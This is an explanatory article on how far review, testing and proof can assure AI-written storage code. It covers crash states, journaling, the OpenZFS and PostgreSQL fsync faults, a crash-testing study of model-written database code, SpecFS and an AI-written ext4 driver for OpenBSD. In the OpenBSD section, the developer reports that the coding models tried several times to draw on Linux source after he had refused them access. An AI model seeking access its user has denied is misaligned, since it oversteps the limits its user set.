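# Assuring AI-written code in storage systems

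## How storage systems keep data and how they lose it

A storage system is the software and hardware that keeps data after the program that produced it ends and the machine loses power. It includes file systems, databases and the firmware inside drives. Assurance is the evidence, gathered before anyone relies on the system, that its code will return the data it accepted. Engineers get that evidence mainly by reviewing the code, testing it, or proving with a computer's help that it meets a precise statement of its task (machine-checked proof). They developed these methods for code written at human speed, but language models now produce file-system and database code faster than people can read it. It is still unclear which methods can keep up, and how much evidence such code needs before it holds irreplaceable data.

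Storage bugs can also be harder to notice and undo than a web server crash, which someone can fix with a restart. A file system that writes the wrong bytes can run for months without any sign of trouble, and by the time somebody opens the file, the backups may hold the wrong bytes too. Following a single write from the program to the disk helps show how this can happen.

### The path of one write

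When a program calls write() to add bytes to a file, the operating system copies them into the page cache, an area of main memory that holds recently used parts of files, and returns at once, before anything has reached the drive. The kernel, the core of the operating system, marks the changed pages as "dirty", meaning newer than the copy on disk, and the file system writes them out later. *Crash Consistency*, a textbook chapter by Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau, puts the delay at perhaps 5 or 30 seconds. The write looks finished during that time because any program that reads the file gets the new bytes from memory, but a power failure would lose them.

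Many drives also contain a volatile write cache and signal completion as soon as data is in it, before the data reaches the magnetic surface or the flash cells, according to the Linux kernel documentation's page *Explicit volatile write back cache control*. The drive may then move blocks to the medium in whatever order is fastest. So even if an operating system writes block A and waits for the completion signal before writing block B, B can survive a power cut when A does not.

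A program that needs a file's data to be durable before it continues calls fsync, a system call. The file system then writes out the file's dirty pages and the metadata that describes the file (its length and the location of its blocks), and sends the drive a flush command to empty the drive's cache. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a flush covers only writes that had already completed, so the file system must wait for its writes to complete before it sends the flush. Linux also offers Forced Unit Access, a flag on a single request that makes the drive signal completion only once that request's data is on the medium.

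Without such commands, most file systems can reorder the effects of a program's calls before persisting them, as a 2015 article in *Communications of the ACM*, also titled *Crash Consistency*, points out. If a program writes one file and then another, only the second may exist after a crash.

All of this depends on drives carrying out the flush command, and some do not. The Arpaci-Dusseaus cite research showing that some manufacturers made their disks ignore flush requests so that they would look faster. *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008), a study of systems from the storage vendor NetApp, describes one disk model that sometimes reported a flush as successful without having committed the data. If the disk then lost power, the data was lost. NetApp's systems recovered only because they kept extra identity information with each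 block and redundant data on other disks.

### Eight crash states for one appended block

Even a small change to a file requires writes to several places on the disk. The Arpaci-Dusseaus' chapter gives the example of a program that appends one 4 KB block to a file whose existing data is in block 4. The file system picks block 5 for the new data and makes three writes. It writes the data to block 5, updates the inode (the record that holds the file's metadata) with the new length and a pointer to block 5, and marks block 5 as in use in the free-space map.

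A crash state is one possible content of the disk if power fails at a given moment. If nothing fixes the order of the three writes, each may or may not have reached the disk when power fails, so there are 2³ = 8 crash states.

| Writes that reached the disk | What the file system finds at restart | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | The old file | None |
| Data | The old file; the new bytes lie in a block still listed as free | None |
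| Inode | The file extends to block 5, which holds old bytes; the map lists block 5 as free | Garbage in the file, and another file may later receive the same block |
| Map | Block 5 counts as used, but no file owns it | Lost space |
| Inode and map | The metadata agrees, but block 5 holds old bytes | Garbage in the file, with nothing in the metadata to show it |
| Inode and data | The file is right, but the map lists block 5 as free | A later file may overwrite the new data |
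| Map and data | The new bytes are on disk, but no file refers to them | Lost space and unreachable data |
| All three | The new file | None |

Five of the eight states are harmful. Two of these only waste space. In two others, the inode points to a block that the map lists as free, which can do more damage later than at the moment of the crash because the file system may allocate block 5 to another file. In the fifth, the inode and map were written but the data was not. This state is in one respect the worst, because the metadata is consistent even though the file contains whatever block 5 held before, possibly part of a file that another user deleted.

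Whether "None" in the table is correct depends on what the system has promised. A system has crash consistency if recovery from every possible crash state gives a result that its promises allow. Before fsync returns, a program has to accept either the old file or the new one. Once fsync has returned successfully, only the result in the last row is acceptable, and the first two rows are data loss.

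The number of states also grows quickly. Twenty unordered writes give 2²⁰ states, a little over a million. A 4 KB write may also be only partly completed, because it covers eight 512-byte sectors and drives treat only each individual sector as indivisible.

Early file systems repaired these inconsistencies at the next start instead of preventing them. The Unix tool fsck scans the whole disk and rebuilds the free-space map from the inodes, which it assumes are correct. This takes minutes or hours on a large volume, and it cannot detect the problem in the fifth row, where the metadata is consistent.

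### How a write-ahead log removes the harmful states

Most current file systems prevent the problem instead, with a technique from databases. A write-ahead log, or journal, is an area of the disk where the system records a group of changes in full before it applies them, so that recovery can apply all or none. For the appended block the steps are these:

1. Write a begin marker and copies of the new data, inode and map to the log, and wait until they are durable.
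2. Write a commit record to the log, small enough to fit in one sector, and wait until it is durable.
3. Write the data, inode and map to their final places.
4. Some time later, once step 3 is durable, mark that part of the log as free.

If the power fails before the commit record is on the medium, recovery finds an incomplete entry and skips it. Nothing has been written to the final places yet, so the file is still the old one. If the power fails after the commit, the final places may be in any of the eight states, but recovery copies all three blocks from the log again, which produces the new file. Copying a block twice does no harm. The drive writes the commit record's sector either whole or not at all, so no other case is possible, and the log reduces the eight possible outcomes to two.

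The protocol works only if the commit record is written last. If the file system issues all the log writes at once, the drive may store the begin marker, the inode, the map and the commit record, then lose power before it stores the data. The entry then looks complete, and recovery copies garbage over block 5. The Linux file system ext4 prevents this another way, by including in the log a checksum of the entry's contents. A checksum is a short number computed from a block of data, and it very probably changes if the data changes. Recovery can therefore detect an incomplete entry even if the file system issued all the writes together.

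Logging everything means writing everything twice, so most file systems log only the metadata and write file contents directly to their final location. The contents must then reach durable storage before the commit record does. If the order is wrong, the problem in the fifth row of the table returns, but the code will still pass any test that doesn't involve a power failure.

Recovery can also destroy data when a block is reused after a deletion. In an example that the Arpaci-Dusseaus take from Stephen Tweedie, one of the main developers of the Linux file system ext3, a user creates a directory whose contents occupy block 1000. The log records that block because directories count as metadata. The user then deletes the directory and creates a file that reuses block 1000, and the file's contents go directly to disk, not to the log. After a crash, recovery replays the log and overwrites the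 new file's contents with the old directory's, even though every step followed the protocol described above. To prevent this, ext3 writes an extra "revoke" record, which keeps recovery from replaying blocks that the user has since deleted.

### Silent and irreversible failure

A silent failure is a wrong result that no component reports when it happens. An irreversible failure is a loss that nobody can undo because no correct copy remains when someone finds it. A silent failure tends to lead to an irreversible one because backups and snapshots (saved earlier versions of the data) are kept for a limited time, and if a fault stays hidden for longer than that, the good copies are gone. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (Wang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) sorts storage failures into five overlapping classes: wrong ordering of concurrent operations, slow drift of persistent structures, faulty crash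 recovery, hardware that doesn't behave as assumed, and inconsistency among machines that hold copies. According to the paper, violations in the first three classes often stay hidden until a later read or reorganisation of the data, or until the next recovery.

Checksums are the usual defence against silent corruption. The system computes and stores a checksum when it writes a block, then computes it again when it reads the block. A mismatch means the bytes changed in between. This catches decayed bits and half-finished writes, but not contents that were already wrong when the system computed the first checksum. If a program should have stored x but computed y, the disk holds y together with the checksum of y, and every later check will succeed.

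Engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, report such a case in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022). A defective processor evaluated 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database and the application to lose data. A checksum computed over the database without those rows would still have been valid.

Studies of a few large fleets have measured how often hardware silently corrupts data. The first big study is old but unusually detailed. Bairavasundaram and colleagues followed 1.53 million NetApp disks for 41 months from January 2004 and counted about 400,000 checksum mismatches. These came from only 3,855 disks: 0.86% of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.065% of the enterprise ones. The median affected disk had 3 bad blocks and the worst had 33,000. More worryingly, 8% of the mismatches on nearline disks were found while the system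 was rebuilding a failed disk from the others, when it is least able to tolerate another bad block.

NetApp's checksums caught all of these. They missed other cases, in which a block had a valid checksum but did not match the parity, the redundant data from which the system can rebuild a lost disk. Possible causes include lost writes, processor miscalculations and software bugs. With only one parity disk, the system cannot tell whether the data or the parity is wrong, and NetApp's systems recomputed the parity from the data. If the data was wrong, this overwrote the parity needed to recover the correct data.

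Flash drives have since replaced many of those disks. In *A Study of SSD Reliability in Large Scale Enterprise Storage Deployments*, Maneas, Mahdaviani and colleagues (2020) examined 1.4 million NetApp flash drives and found that suspected lost writes accounted for 13.54% of replacements. Each year, 0.023% of drives were replaced for this reason. These figures depend on a rule of thumb that attributes the errors to a drive if several occur on that drive and none on any other, so the true cause may lie elsewhere.

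Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million processors in Google's data centres silently compute wrong results because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The count ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms, and they regard these figures as lower bounds. On two of the platforms, known bad processors had a median rate of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 50 days. At 1,000 per million, a fleet of 100,000 processors would contain about a hundred that occasionally send wrong data to the storage layer, which then gives that data valid checksums.

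These rates are for hardware, which mostly fails one device at a time. A software fault is present in every machine that runs the release, including those that hold the spare copies. Two faults in well-regarded, human-written code show how long such faults can last.

### A gap of a few dozen instructions in OpenZFS

People choose OpenZFS, the open-source successor of Sun Microsystems' ZFS file system, largely because it detects and repairs corruption. In November 2023, users reported that some copied files contained stretches of zeros in place of data. Norris (2024), one of the developers who worked on the fix, describes what happened in *Dirty deals*.

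The fault concerned "holes", which are blocks consisting entirely of zeros that OpenZFS records without storing the zeros themselves. Copying programs use the system call lseek to find holes so that they can skip them. OpenZFS can locate holes only from blocks already on disk, so it first checks whether the file is dirty, meaning that it has unwritten changes, and if so it normally waits for them to be written. The check looked for the file's metadata record on a list of dirty records. During a write-out, however, the code took the record off that list before it had written the data blocks. For a moment, which Norris puts at tens of processor instructions, a file with unwritten data looked clean. If a program looked for holes in that moment, OpenZFS reported a hole where the data should be.

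Version 9.2 of GNU Coreutils, the package that supplies the cp command on most Linux systems, had started to check with the file system for holes. When OpenZFS wrongly reported a hole, cp skipped the data there and wrote zeros to the copy. OpenZFS stored those zeros with a correct checksum, so scrubbing, the periodic re-reading of every block against its checksum, found no error. The FreeBSD project, whose operating system includes OpenZFS, confirmed in its notice to users that the original file was intact. The data was permanently lost only if someone deleted the original after copying it, as people do when they move to a new disk.

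The developers first blamed block cloning, a new feature in version 2.2.0, and put out a release that turned it off by default. Then on 23 November someone ran the test program on the older 2.1 series, which had no block cloning, and it failed there too. Developers have since confirmed the bug in version 0.6.5, from September 2015. The suspicious form of the check goes back to a 2006 Sun commit, though nobody knows whether it could fail at that time. From March 2017 to November 2021, five patches changed the check, in effect switching it back and forth between testing the record and testing its data. According to Norris, the people who wrote them "had seen something wrong, but hadn't fully understood it".

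The repair in version 2.2.2 tests both conditions. Norris calls it a good-enough workaround. It leaves the gap in place and relies on every change that matters to holes having a record of dirty data. The patch also added a comment, visible in FreeBSD's copy of the code, that begins "Do not change this lightly!" Before the repair, users could change a setting that made the symptom almost disappear. This altered the timing but left the fault in place, so an absence of corrupt files did not prove that the fault was gone.

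### What PostgreSQL took fsync to mean

The code in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, did what its developers intended, but they were mistaken about the layer below it. PostgreSQL keeps its own write-ahead log on top of the file system. At intervals it performs a checkpoint, in which it calls fsync on its data files and, when that succeeds, discards the part of the log it no longer needs. This corresponds to step 4 of the protocol above, and it is safe only if the data files are durable. The assumption behind it, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's page *Fsync Errors*, is that a successful fsync means all of a file's data is on disk.

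On Linux, a successful fsync means only that "all writes since the last fsync have hit disk", as Craig Ringer (2018) explained in *PostgreSQL's handling of fsync() errors is unsafe and risks data loss*, a message to the PostgreSQL mailing list. He reported a user whose data became corrupt after a storage error. The kernel tries to write a dirty page, the drive returns an error, and the kernel marks the page clean anyway. PostgreSQL calls fsync, gets the error, and tries again. The second call succeeds because no dirty page is left to write. PostgreSQL then completes its checkpoint and discards the log. The change now exists only in memory, in a page that the kernel may drop whenever it needs the space. The successful retry hides the failure, and without the log PostgreSQL may be unable to recover the change.

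Whether a process received the error depended on the Linux kernel version. Before 4.13, the error could get lost in several ways. In 4.13 and 4.15, a process learned only of errors that occurred after it had opened the file, which did not suit PostgreSQL because a separate process does its checkpointing. With rare exceptions, later versions report the first error once, even to a process that opens the file afterwards. FreeBSD has kept pages dirty after a failed write since 1999, so a retry attempts the write again, and database code that relied on retrying was safe there but not on Linux.

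When fsync fails, PostgreSQL now shuts itself down and recovers from its log. Its developers added this change to every release from 9.4 on, and the MySQL and MongoDB storage engine teams made similar changes. But in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020) tested PostgreSQL, SQLite, Redis and two other widely used storage programs on three Linux file systems, and found that none of the programs' strategies for handling a failed fsync was sufficient.

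### What review, testing and proof examine

In review, a person or a language model reads the code without running it, usually one change at a time, and judges whether it does what it should. In OpenZFS, five rounds of changes to the faulty check left the fault in place. Testing runs the code on chosen inputs, perhaps with simulated power failures, and compares each result with an oracle, the rule for deciding whether a result is right. A run that misses the gap of a few dozen instructions does not reveal it, and a test that looks only for error messages will pass a file full of zeros. A proof shows that every run permitted by a mathematical model of the system satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. The argument is verified by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The result holds only if the trusted base does, that is,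 everything the proof assumes without proving it, such as the behaviour of the drive and the kernel. A proof of PostgreSQL's checkpoint that assumed the developers' reading of fsync could have passed the checker, and PostgreSQL could still have lost data on Linux.

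## AI-written storage code and the faults found in it

People wrote the faulty code in OpenZFS and PostgreSQL, and both systems were in wide use for years before anyone understood the faults. AI-written storage code has almost no history of wide use yet. Most of the evidence about its faults comes from experiments on small programs, and the rest comes from a few larger systems that models have written since 2025. The small programs matter because a database's guarantees hold only if application code uses it correctly.

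### A refund paid twice

*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) describes a function that a language model wrote for an online shop. When a customer asks for a refund, the function adds the order's price to the customer's credit, marks the order as refunded, and calls commit() to make the changes permanent. The code is short and readable, and it passes every functional test.

Suppose the server restarts after the function has added the credit but before it has marked the order. An operator notices the failed job and runs it again. For an order of 50, the outcome depends on a setting that appears nowhere in the function:

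| Database mode | Before | After the crash | After the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order refunded |
| Autocommit | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order paid | Credit 100, order refunded |

The difference comes from transactions, which are groups of changes that a database saves either completely or not at all. In its default mode, sqlite3, the Python library for the SQLite database, opens a transaction before the first statement that changes data and keeps it open until the program calls commit(). The crash interrupts this transaction, so SQLite discards the credit and the second run starts from a clean state. In autocommit mode, the library opens no transaction, and SQLite saves each statement's changes as soon as it runs. The credit therefore survives the crash, and the second run adds it again. No component reports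 an error, so this is a silent failure.

The code that calls the function supplies its database connection and determines the connection's mode. Both modes are common. Django, a popular Python framework for websites, uses autocommit by default, while psycopg, the usual PostgreSQL driver for Python, opens transactions implicitly as sqlite3 does. In sqlite3's default mode, the refund function is what Mahmud and colleagues call "safe by accident". A developer who crash-tests it in that mode will find nothing wrong, because the library supplies a protection that the code lacks.

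### How the researchers crashed 9,100 solutions

To find out how common this is, they wrote 24 tasks that a developer might give a coding assistant, such as transferring money, placing an order or saving a user's settings. Eleven tasks use only a SQLite database, eight add an effect outside the database, such as an email or an uploaded file, and five use only files. Each prompt contains the function's signature, the data layout and the business rule, with no mention of crashes.

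Six of the ten models were small code models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, that the researchers ran on their own hardware. The other four, accessed over the internet, were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-120b. None of these four was its maker's most capable model. Each model answered every task ten times under each of several wordings, for a total of 910 solutions per model. In the plain wording, the researchers gave only the task. In one variant they added that the code would run in production, and in another they asked for code that stays consistent after a crash and is safe to re-run. For the database tasks, they also used a variant stating that the connection was in autocommit mode.

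The test program first runs each solution normally and continues only if the result is correct. It then intercepts every call that changes something outside the solution's own memory: each database statement and commit, each file write, rename or deletion, and each email. It crashes the solution just before such a call, runs it again with the same arguments in a fresh process, and inspects the data. It does this in both database modes, at up to 40 points per solution. The study ran 202,401 scenarios in total.

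Some solutions built "unique" identifiers from the current time, so a re-run looked safe only if it happened within the same second. The researchers therefore simulated the clock and started every re-run ten simulated minutes after the crash.

A solution counts as unsafe if some crash in the default mode leaves the data half-updated, for example with money taken from one account but not added to the other. If this happens only in autocommit mode, the solution is safe by accident. If it happens in neither mode, the solution is safe by design. For most tasks, the researchers counted repeated work, such as a second email, separately. Two people judged 48 randomly chosen cases without seeing the program's results and agreed with them on 43. The five disagreements were about how to apply the rules, such as whether a leftover file that nothing refers to counts as damage.

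### Protection that belongs to the library

With the plain prompt, none of the 1,092 working database solutions left the data half-updated in the default mode, but 54% did in autocommit mode (95% confidence interval 41% to 66%). The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. All of the solutions still gave correct results in autocommit mode when nothing crashed, so a functional test in that mode would not have exposed the fault either.

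A reader could easily miss it too. About 70% of the working database code had no transaction control. Another 12% used the Python construct `with conn:`, which looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode, and 73% of this code was safe by accident. Only the remaining 19%, which opened its own transaction with BEGIN, never depended on the library's default.

On the tasks that use only a database, sqlite3's default mode hides most of the trouble by opening a transaction automatically, so only 8% of working solutions were unsafe. The exception is a task that adds a column to a table and fills it in, because sqlite3 opens no automatic transaction for a change to a table's structure. On that task, 98% of the small models' working code was unsafe.

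File systems offer programs no comparable default, and 68% of the working solutions to the file tasks were unsafe. The unsafe share was 1% for appending an entry to a ledger, 79% for saving a user's settings and 91% for changing a configuration option. Programs commonly lose such a file by opening it for writing, which empties it, and then crashing before they write the new contents. The usual precaution is to write a second file and rename it over the old one.

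Tasks that combined the database with an outside effect were nearly as bad, at 60%, because a database transaction cannot undo an outside effect such as a sent email. In one example, the model's code sends each message before recording it as sent, so a crash between the two steps makes the next run send it again. The prompt had mentioned that the email service accepts an identifier and drops repeated messages with the same identifier, but the code did not supply one.

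Across all 24 tasks, 39% of the working solutions were unsafe even in the default mode. Under the strictest measure, the second run must finish the work exactly once after any crash in either mode. Claude Sonnet 5 met this measure in 60% of its working solutions and Qwen3-Coder-30B in 2%. Only five solutions gave different results depending on whether the crash killed the process outright or raised an error that the code could catch. The outcome depended on the order and grouping of the writes, and error handling could rarely make up for a bad order.

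### Asking for crash safety, and repairing code that lacks it

Developers might try to avoid these faults by putting more information in the prompt. The next table gives the share of working database code that was unsafe in autocommit mode under each prompt wording.

| Wording of the prompt | Small code models | Models reached over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain task | 78% | 54% |
| "This code will run in production" | 73% | 43% |
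| Explicit request for crash safety | 52% | 27% |
| Statement that the connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |

Stating the mode had little effect on the small models, which kept writing code that needed a transaction even though that mode would not provide one. The larger models responded to the stated mode about as well as to an explicit request. Two of them, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also received a control sentence of the same form that named the default mode. The control lowered their unsafe share by only 5 or 6 points, so most of their improvement with the original sentence came from the mode it named.

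An explicit request helped both groups, but unevenly. In the default mode and over all tasks, 6% of the larger models' working code was still unsafe, compared with 37% of the small models'. The share of solutions that repeated work on a second run fell from 18% to 0.3% for the larger models, but only from 33% to 29% for the small ones. With the request, the small models also produced more code that didn't work at all. The results suggest that a capable model can often write crash-safe code but doesn't do so unless asked.

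The repair experiment gave similar results. Mahmud and colleagues gave all ten models 265 unsafe solutions that the small models had written, along with the requirement and a report that testing had found a violation. The four larger models fixed 85% to 98% in one attempt and 95% to 99% after two. The best small model fixed 61% after two attempts, and 13% to 34% of the small models' repairs introduced a kind of failure that the original did not have. Giving the models details of the failing crash, instead of just telling them that the code had failed, raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points. The researchers did not test repair on code that was already safe, so running every function through a repair step could also cause harm.

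The rates apply to 24 small Python tasks that the researchers chose, not to a sample of real code, and each solution was a single attempt without tests or tools. An agent that ran its own tests might do better, though a test in the default mode would give it the same false reassurance. The study had no human baseline. People may depend on the same default just as often, and the researchers do not claim that people write safer code. The crashes were also mild by the standards of storage engineering, because killing a process leaves the page cache intact, while a power failure erases it. The researchers did not test power failures or crashes during recovery, and they regard their unsafe rates as lower bounds.

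### SpecFS, a file system generated from a specification

Unlike a refund function, which fits in a single prompt, a file system has many parts that must be consistent with one another. *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which won a best paper award at the FAST storage conference, presents SysSpec, a framework for generating a file system. The researchers used it to make one called SpecFS.

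Liu and colleagues were motivated by the amount of work that maintaining a file system takes. They classified all 3,157 changes to the Linux file system ext4 between its first release and Linux 6.15, and found that 82.4% were bug fixes or maintenance and only 5.1% added features. One feature, a faster form of logging called fast commit, took nine changes to introduce and then about 80 to repair and tidy. In one of its bugs, a function returned early and skipped a clean-up step, which lost updates to metadata. They propose that developers maintain a precise description of the file system and let models rewrite the code whenever the description changes.

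The description has three parts. The functionality part states what must be true before each function runs and what must be true afterwards. For example, the function that creates a file must either create a new inode with an entry in the right directory and return 0, or return -1. This part can also contain invariants, which must hold at all times (such as "the root directory always exists"), and an outline of the algorithm for difficult functions. The modularity part lists what each module may rely on from other modules and what it guarantees to them. The concurrency part states which locks each function needs, takes and releases, because several programs may use the file system at once.

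The specification borrows this structure from formal verification but is written in disciplined English, which a proof checker cannot read. An ordinary prompt might ask for the file size to be updated if necessary, whereas SysSpec requires the new size to equal max(old size, offset + length). A language model judges whether the code meets the specification.

Generation proceeds one module at a time, with modules of at most 500 lines so that each fits comfortably in a model's working context:

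1. A model writes a version of the module that would be correct if only one program used it.
2. A second model compares this version with the specification and returns specific objections, and the first model tries again until there are none or it runs out of attempts.
3. The first model adds the locks, following the concurrency part, and the second model checks the result in the same way.
4. When all modules are ready, another agent reviews them against the full specification and runs regression tests on the whole file system.

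Liu and colleagues argue that checking code against a list of rules is easier than writing it, and that two different models are very unlikely to make the same mistakes. Their measurements only slightly support this. With the full specification but without the final validation, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly wrote four of the five modules that need locks, and with validation it got all five right. The specification mattered much more. With only the functionality part, the model got 12 of the other 40 modules right, and adding the modularity part raised this to all 40.

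To change the file system, a developer edits the specification instead of the C code. The edit, called a spec patch, is a set of changes ordered by dependency. For example, a patch for storing files as extents (runs of adjacent blocks) first defines the data structure for an extent, then changes the low-level read and write operations to use it, and finally changes the module that manages inodes. This last module provides the same guarantees as before, so it can replace the old version without changes elsewhere. Models regenerate the affected modules in that order. In a trial with four students, adding extents took 1.5 hours this way and 4.5 hours by hand. Writing the rename function, which is prone to deadlock, took 2.4 hours this way and 13 hours by hand.

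SpecFS has 45 modules and about 4,300 lines of generated C. Its design follows AtomFS, an earlier hand-written, formally verified file system. A module counted as correct if it passed the functional tests and a person judged it equivalent to a hand-written version. By this standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated all 45 modules correctly. Gemini's accuracy was 81.8% when it received an ordinary description and the code of the neighbouring modules. SpecFS failed 64 of 754 tests in xfstests, a regression suite for Linux file systems. The team attributes all 64 failures to functions that SpecFS does not implement.

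The team then used spec patches to add ten features from the ext family:

- Indirect blocks, extents, and inline data for very small files change how files are stored.
- Pre-allocation of several blocks, a faster index for the pre-allocated blocks, and delayed allocation change when and where the file system assigns space.
- Metadata checksums, encryption and logging add protection.
- Finer timestamps change the contents of the inode.

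The logging feature is a write-ahead log, but the team did not test crash recovery with it. SpecFS runs in memory as an ordinary program outside the kernel and has no direct access to a disk. It also does not consider crash consistency, according to the paper's discussion of limitations. The functional tests show that the file system still works with the log in place, but they could not detect a commit record written too early.

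Delayed allocation removed up to 99.9% of data writes in one workload by collecting them in a buffer, but this leaves the data at risk from a crash for longer. A program that calls fsync needs its buffered data written to disk before the call returns. If the specification left this out, the generated code could still pass every test that doesn't involve a crash. The method could cover crashes, because a developer can write a condition about recovery as easily as one about return values. But someone would have to write that condition and then test or prove that the generated code meets it.

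The same team has since extended the method to a complete operating system, generated from about 8,000 lines of specification (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *OSFoundry*). The system starts up, runs a standard set of user programs and passes all 70 of its functional tests. The team describes its checks as lightweight validation and does not offer a machine-checked proof.

### An ext4 driver for OpenBSD

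SpecFS was a research prototype, but in March 2026 Thomas de Grivel offered an AI-written driver for ext4, a Linux file system, to an operating system that people use. That system was OpenBSD, which is free and known for its attention to security. In his blog post *OpenBSD ext4fs update* (2025), which he kept extending until March 2026, de Grivel credits the code to ChatGPT and Claude Code. He reviewed it, built the kernel, restarted the machine and tested. In October 2025 the driver could mount a volume but crashed the kernel. By 13 March 2026 it could read and write.

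De Grivel acknowledges that he doesn't know OpenBSD's internals. The models worked mainly from OpenBSD's existing driver for ext2, an older relative of ext4, and from the documentation of the disk format. He found that the documentation was wrong about the checksum calculation, and he and ChatGPT spent days working out the correct one. He says that no Linux source file was read and that he refused whenever a model asked for access. According to a later entry, the models tried to take inspiration from the Linux source perhaps five times before he stopped them.

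De Grivel posted the driver to an OpenBSD mailing list on 17 March. Corbet (2026) reports in *Vibe-coded ext4 for OpenBSD*, on the Linux news site LWN, that de Grivel said the driver had full read and write access and passed e2fsck, the version of fsck for ext4, but did not support journaling. Passing e2fsck is useful evidence that the driver's metadata is internally consistent, but it provides little evidence about file contents (compare the fifth row of the crash-state table). Without journaling, the driver lacks ext4's main protection against power failures.

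De Grivel's blog also describes unpublished code that replays an existing log when mounting a volume after an unclean shutdown. He planned to audit the code again before releasing it. Mistakes in replay can destroy good files, for example if the driver ignores revoke records.

The discussion that followed was mostly about copyright. Linux's ext4 code is under the GPL, which requires derived works to use the same licence, and OpenBSD does not want such code. One participant worried that even code written from the available documentation would fall under the GPL. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, replied that copyright law allows people to reimplement structures and algorithms. He objected instead that neither the law nor the software community recognises the person who directs an AI system as the author of its output, and that AI companies have no recognised claim either. Without a copyright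 holder, nobody can grant OpenBSD the permission it needs to redistribute the code. Damien Miller, another developer, said the project could not risk a later ruling that made the code a legal liability. De Raadt said there was no chance of the code being accepted. On 23 March de Grivel announced that he would remove all AI-generated code and keep only what he had written himself.

The refusal therefore doesn't show whether the driver was safe to use. Corbet also questions who will maintain such code after it is merged if its nominal author doesn't understand it. In the OpenZFS case, even the project's own developers repeatedly patched a fault without fully understanding it.

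### Whether AI-written code has more faults than human code

Neither *Safe by Accident* nor the file-system projects compare models with people on the same work. Some general studies do, and their results depend heavily on what they measure. The largest, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), covers 787,562 functions. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo took Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects and had models rewrite each one from its documentation and signature. They used DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and its gpt-oss-20B for C.

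The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. In C, where the human code came largely from kernels and other systems software, the models' functions averaged 11 lines and the human ones 26. Improta and colleagues attribute the difference to missing functionality, including error handling, unusual cases and parameter checks. Part of it may come from the set-up, which limited each answer to 512 tokens and gave the models none of the surrounding project. If their explanation is right, it is worrying for storage, because a function that ignores a failed fsync is shorter than one that handles it, and the two behave identically until a drive returns an error.

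An automatic scanner found more security weaknesses, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java than in the human code, but in C the human code had more high-severity findings. The researchers also ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The scanners reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security weaknesses in about a third. These tasks came from a set chosen because they tend to produce such findings, so the rates for everyday work are probably lower.

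A scanner that reads code without running it produces warnings, and a warning may not correspond to a real fault. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, a different team from that of *Safe by Accident*, examined how much the choice of tool matters. They collected 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest problems. People had written 1,695 of them, and Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B wrote the rest. The team checked them with several kinds of tool:

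| Tool | How it works | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds for AI code relative to human code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | Report memory and arithmetic errors while the program runs on test inputs | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| cppcheck | Searches the source for suspicious patterns | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% | 0.68 |
| clang-tidy | Searches the source for suspicious patterns | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% | Not reported |
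| ESBMC | Searches for any input that causes an error, following each loop for up to ten rounds | 57% of those it could decide | 60% of those it could decide | 0.75 |

The models' code looks about twice as risky as people's code under the sanitizers, but somewhat safer under the other tools. The adjusted figures account for differences between problems and, where they mattered, for test results or program length. Length was the dominant factor in the cppcheck results, where longer programs get more warnings whoever writes them.

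The tools also flagged mostly different programs. Among the 4,962 programs that all of them could examine, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs were in both groups. For example, one program by Gemma counts loop iterations in a variable that overflows after about two billion. The sanitizers caught the overflow on three of the eight test inputs, but ESBMC stopped after ten iterations and found no error. ESBMC, in turn, flags some programs that the sanitizers don't, because it often reports failures for inputs that the contest rules forbid.

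The sanitizer result is the most reliable of these because it records errors that actually occurred. ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, and on a much larger share of the human-written ones, so Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues treat its comparison as descriptive. They also limit their claims to the three models they tested, which are older and smaller than the leading models.

Even the sanitizer result needs careful reading, because most of the AI programs flagged also failed functional tests. Only 19% of all the AI programs passed every functional test, against 75% of the human ones. Of the 614 flagged AI programs, 600 failed at least one test, so a developer who ran the tests first would have rejected nearly all of them. Of the 43 flagged human programs, 16 failed at least one. Among programs that passed every test, the sanitizers flagged 1.8% of the AI programs and 3.6% of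 the human ones. Functional tests would not have caught the refund function, which fails only when something interrupts it.

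## Code review by people and by language models

The refund function passed every functional test, but a careful reader could have caught the fault by asking what the database would hold if the program stopped between two statements. Reviewers of storage code face many questions of this kind, and they often can't answer them from the lines under review alone.

### What a reviewer has to reconstruct

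Reviewers usually read a diff, which shows the changed lines of a program with a few unchanged lines around them. Suppose a diff contains this simplified code for committing an entry to a write-ahead log:

```
write_to_log(begin_marker, data, inode, map)
wait_for_completion()
flush_drive_cache()
write_to_log(commit_record)
wait_for_completion()
flush_drive_cache()
```

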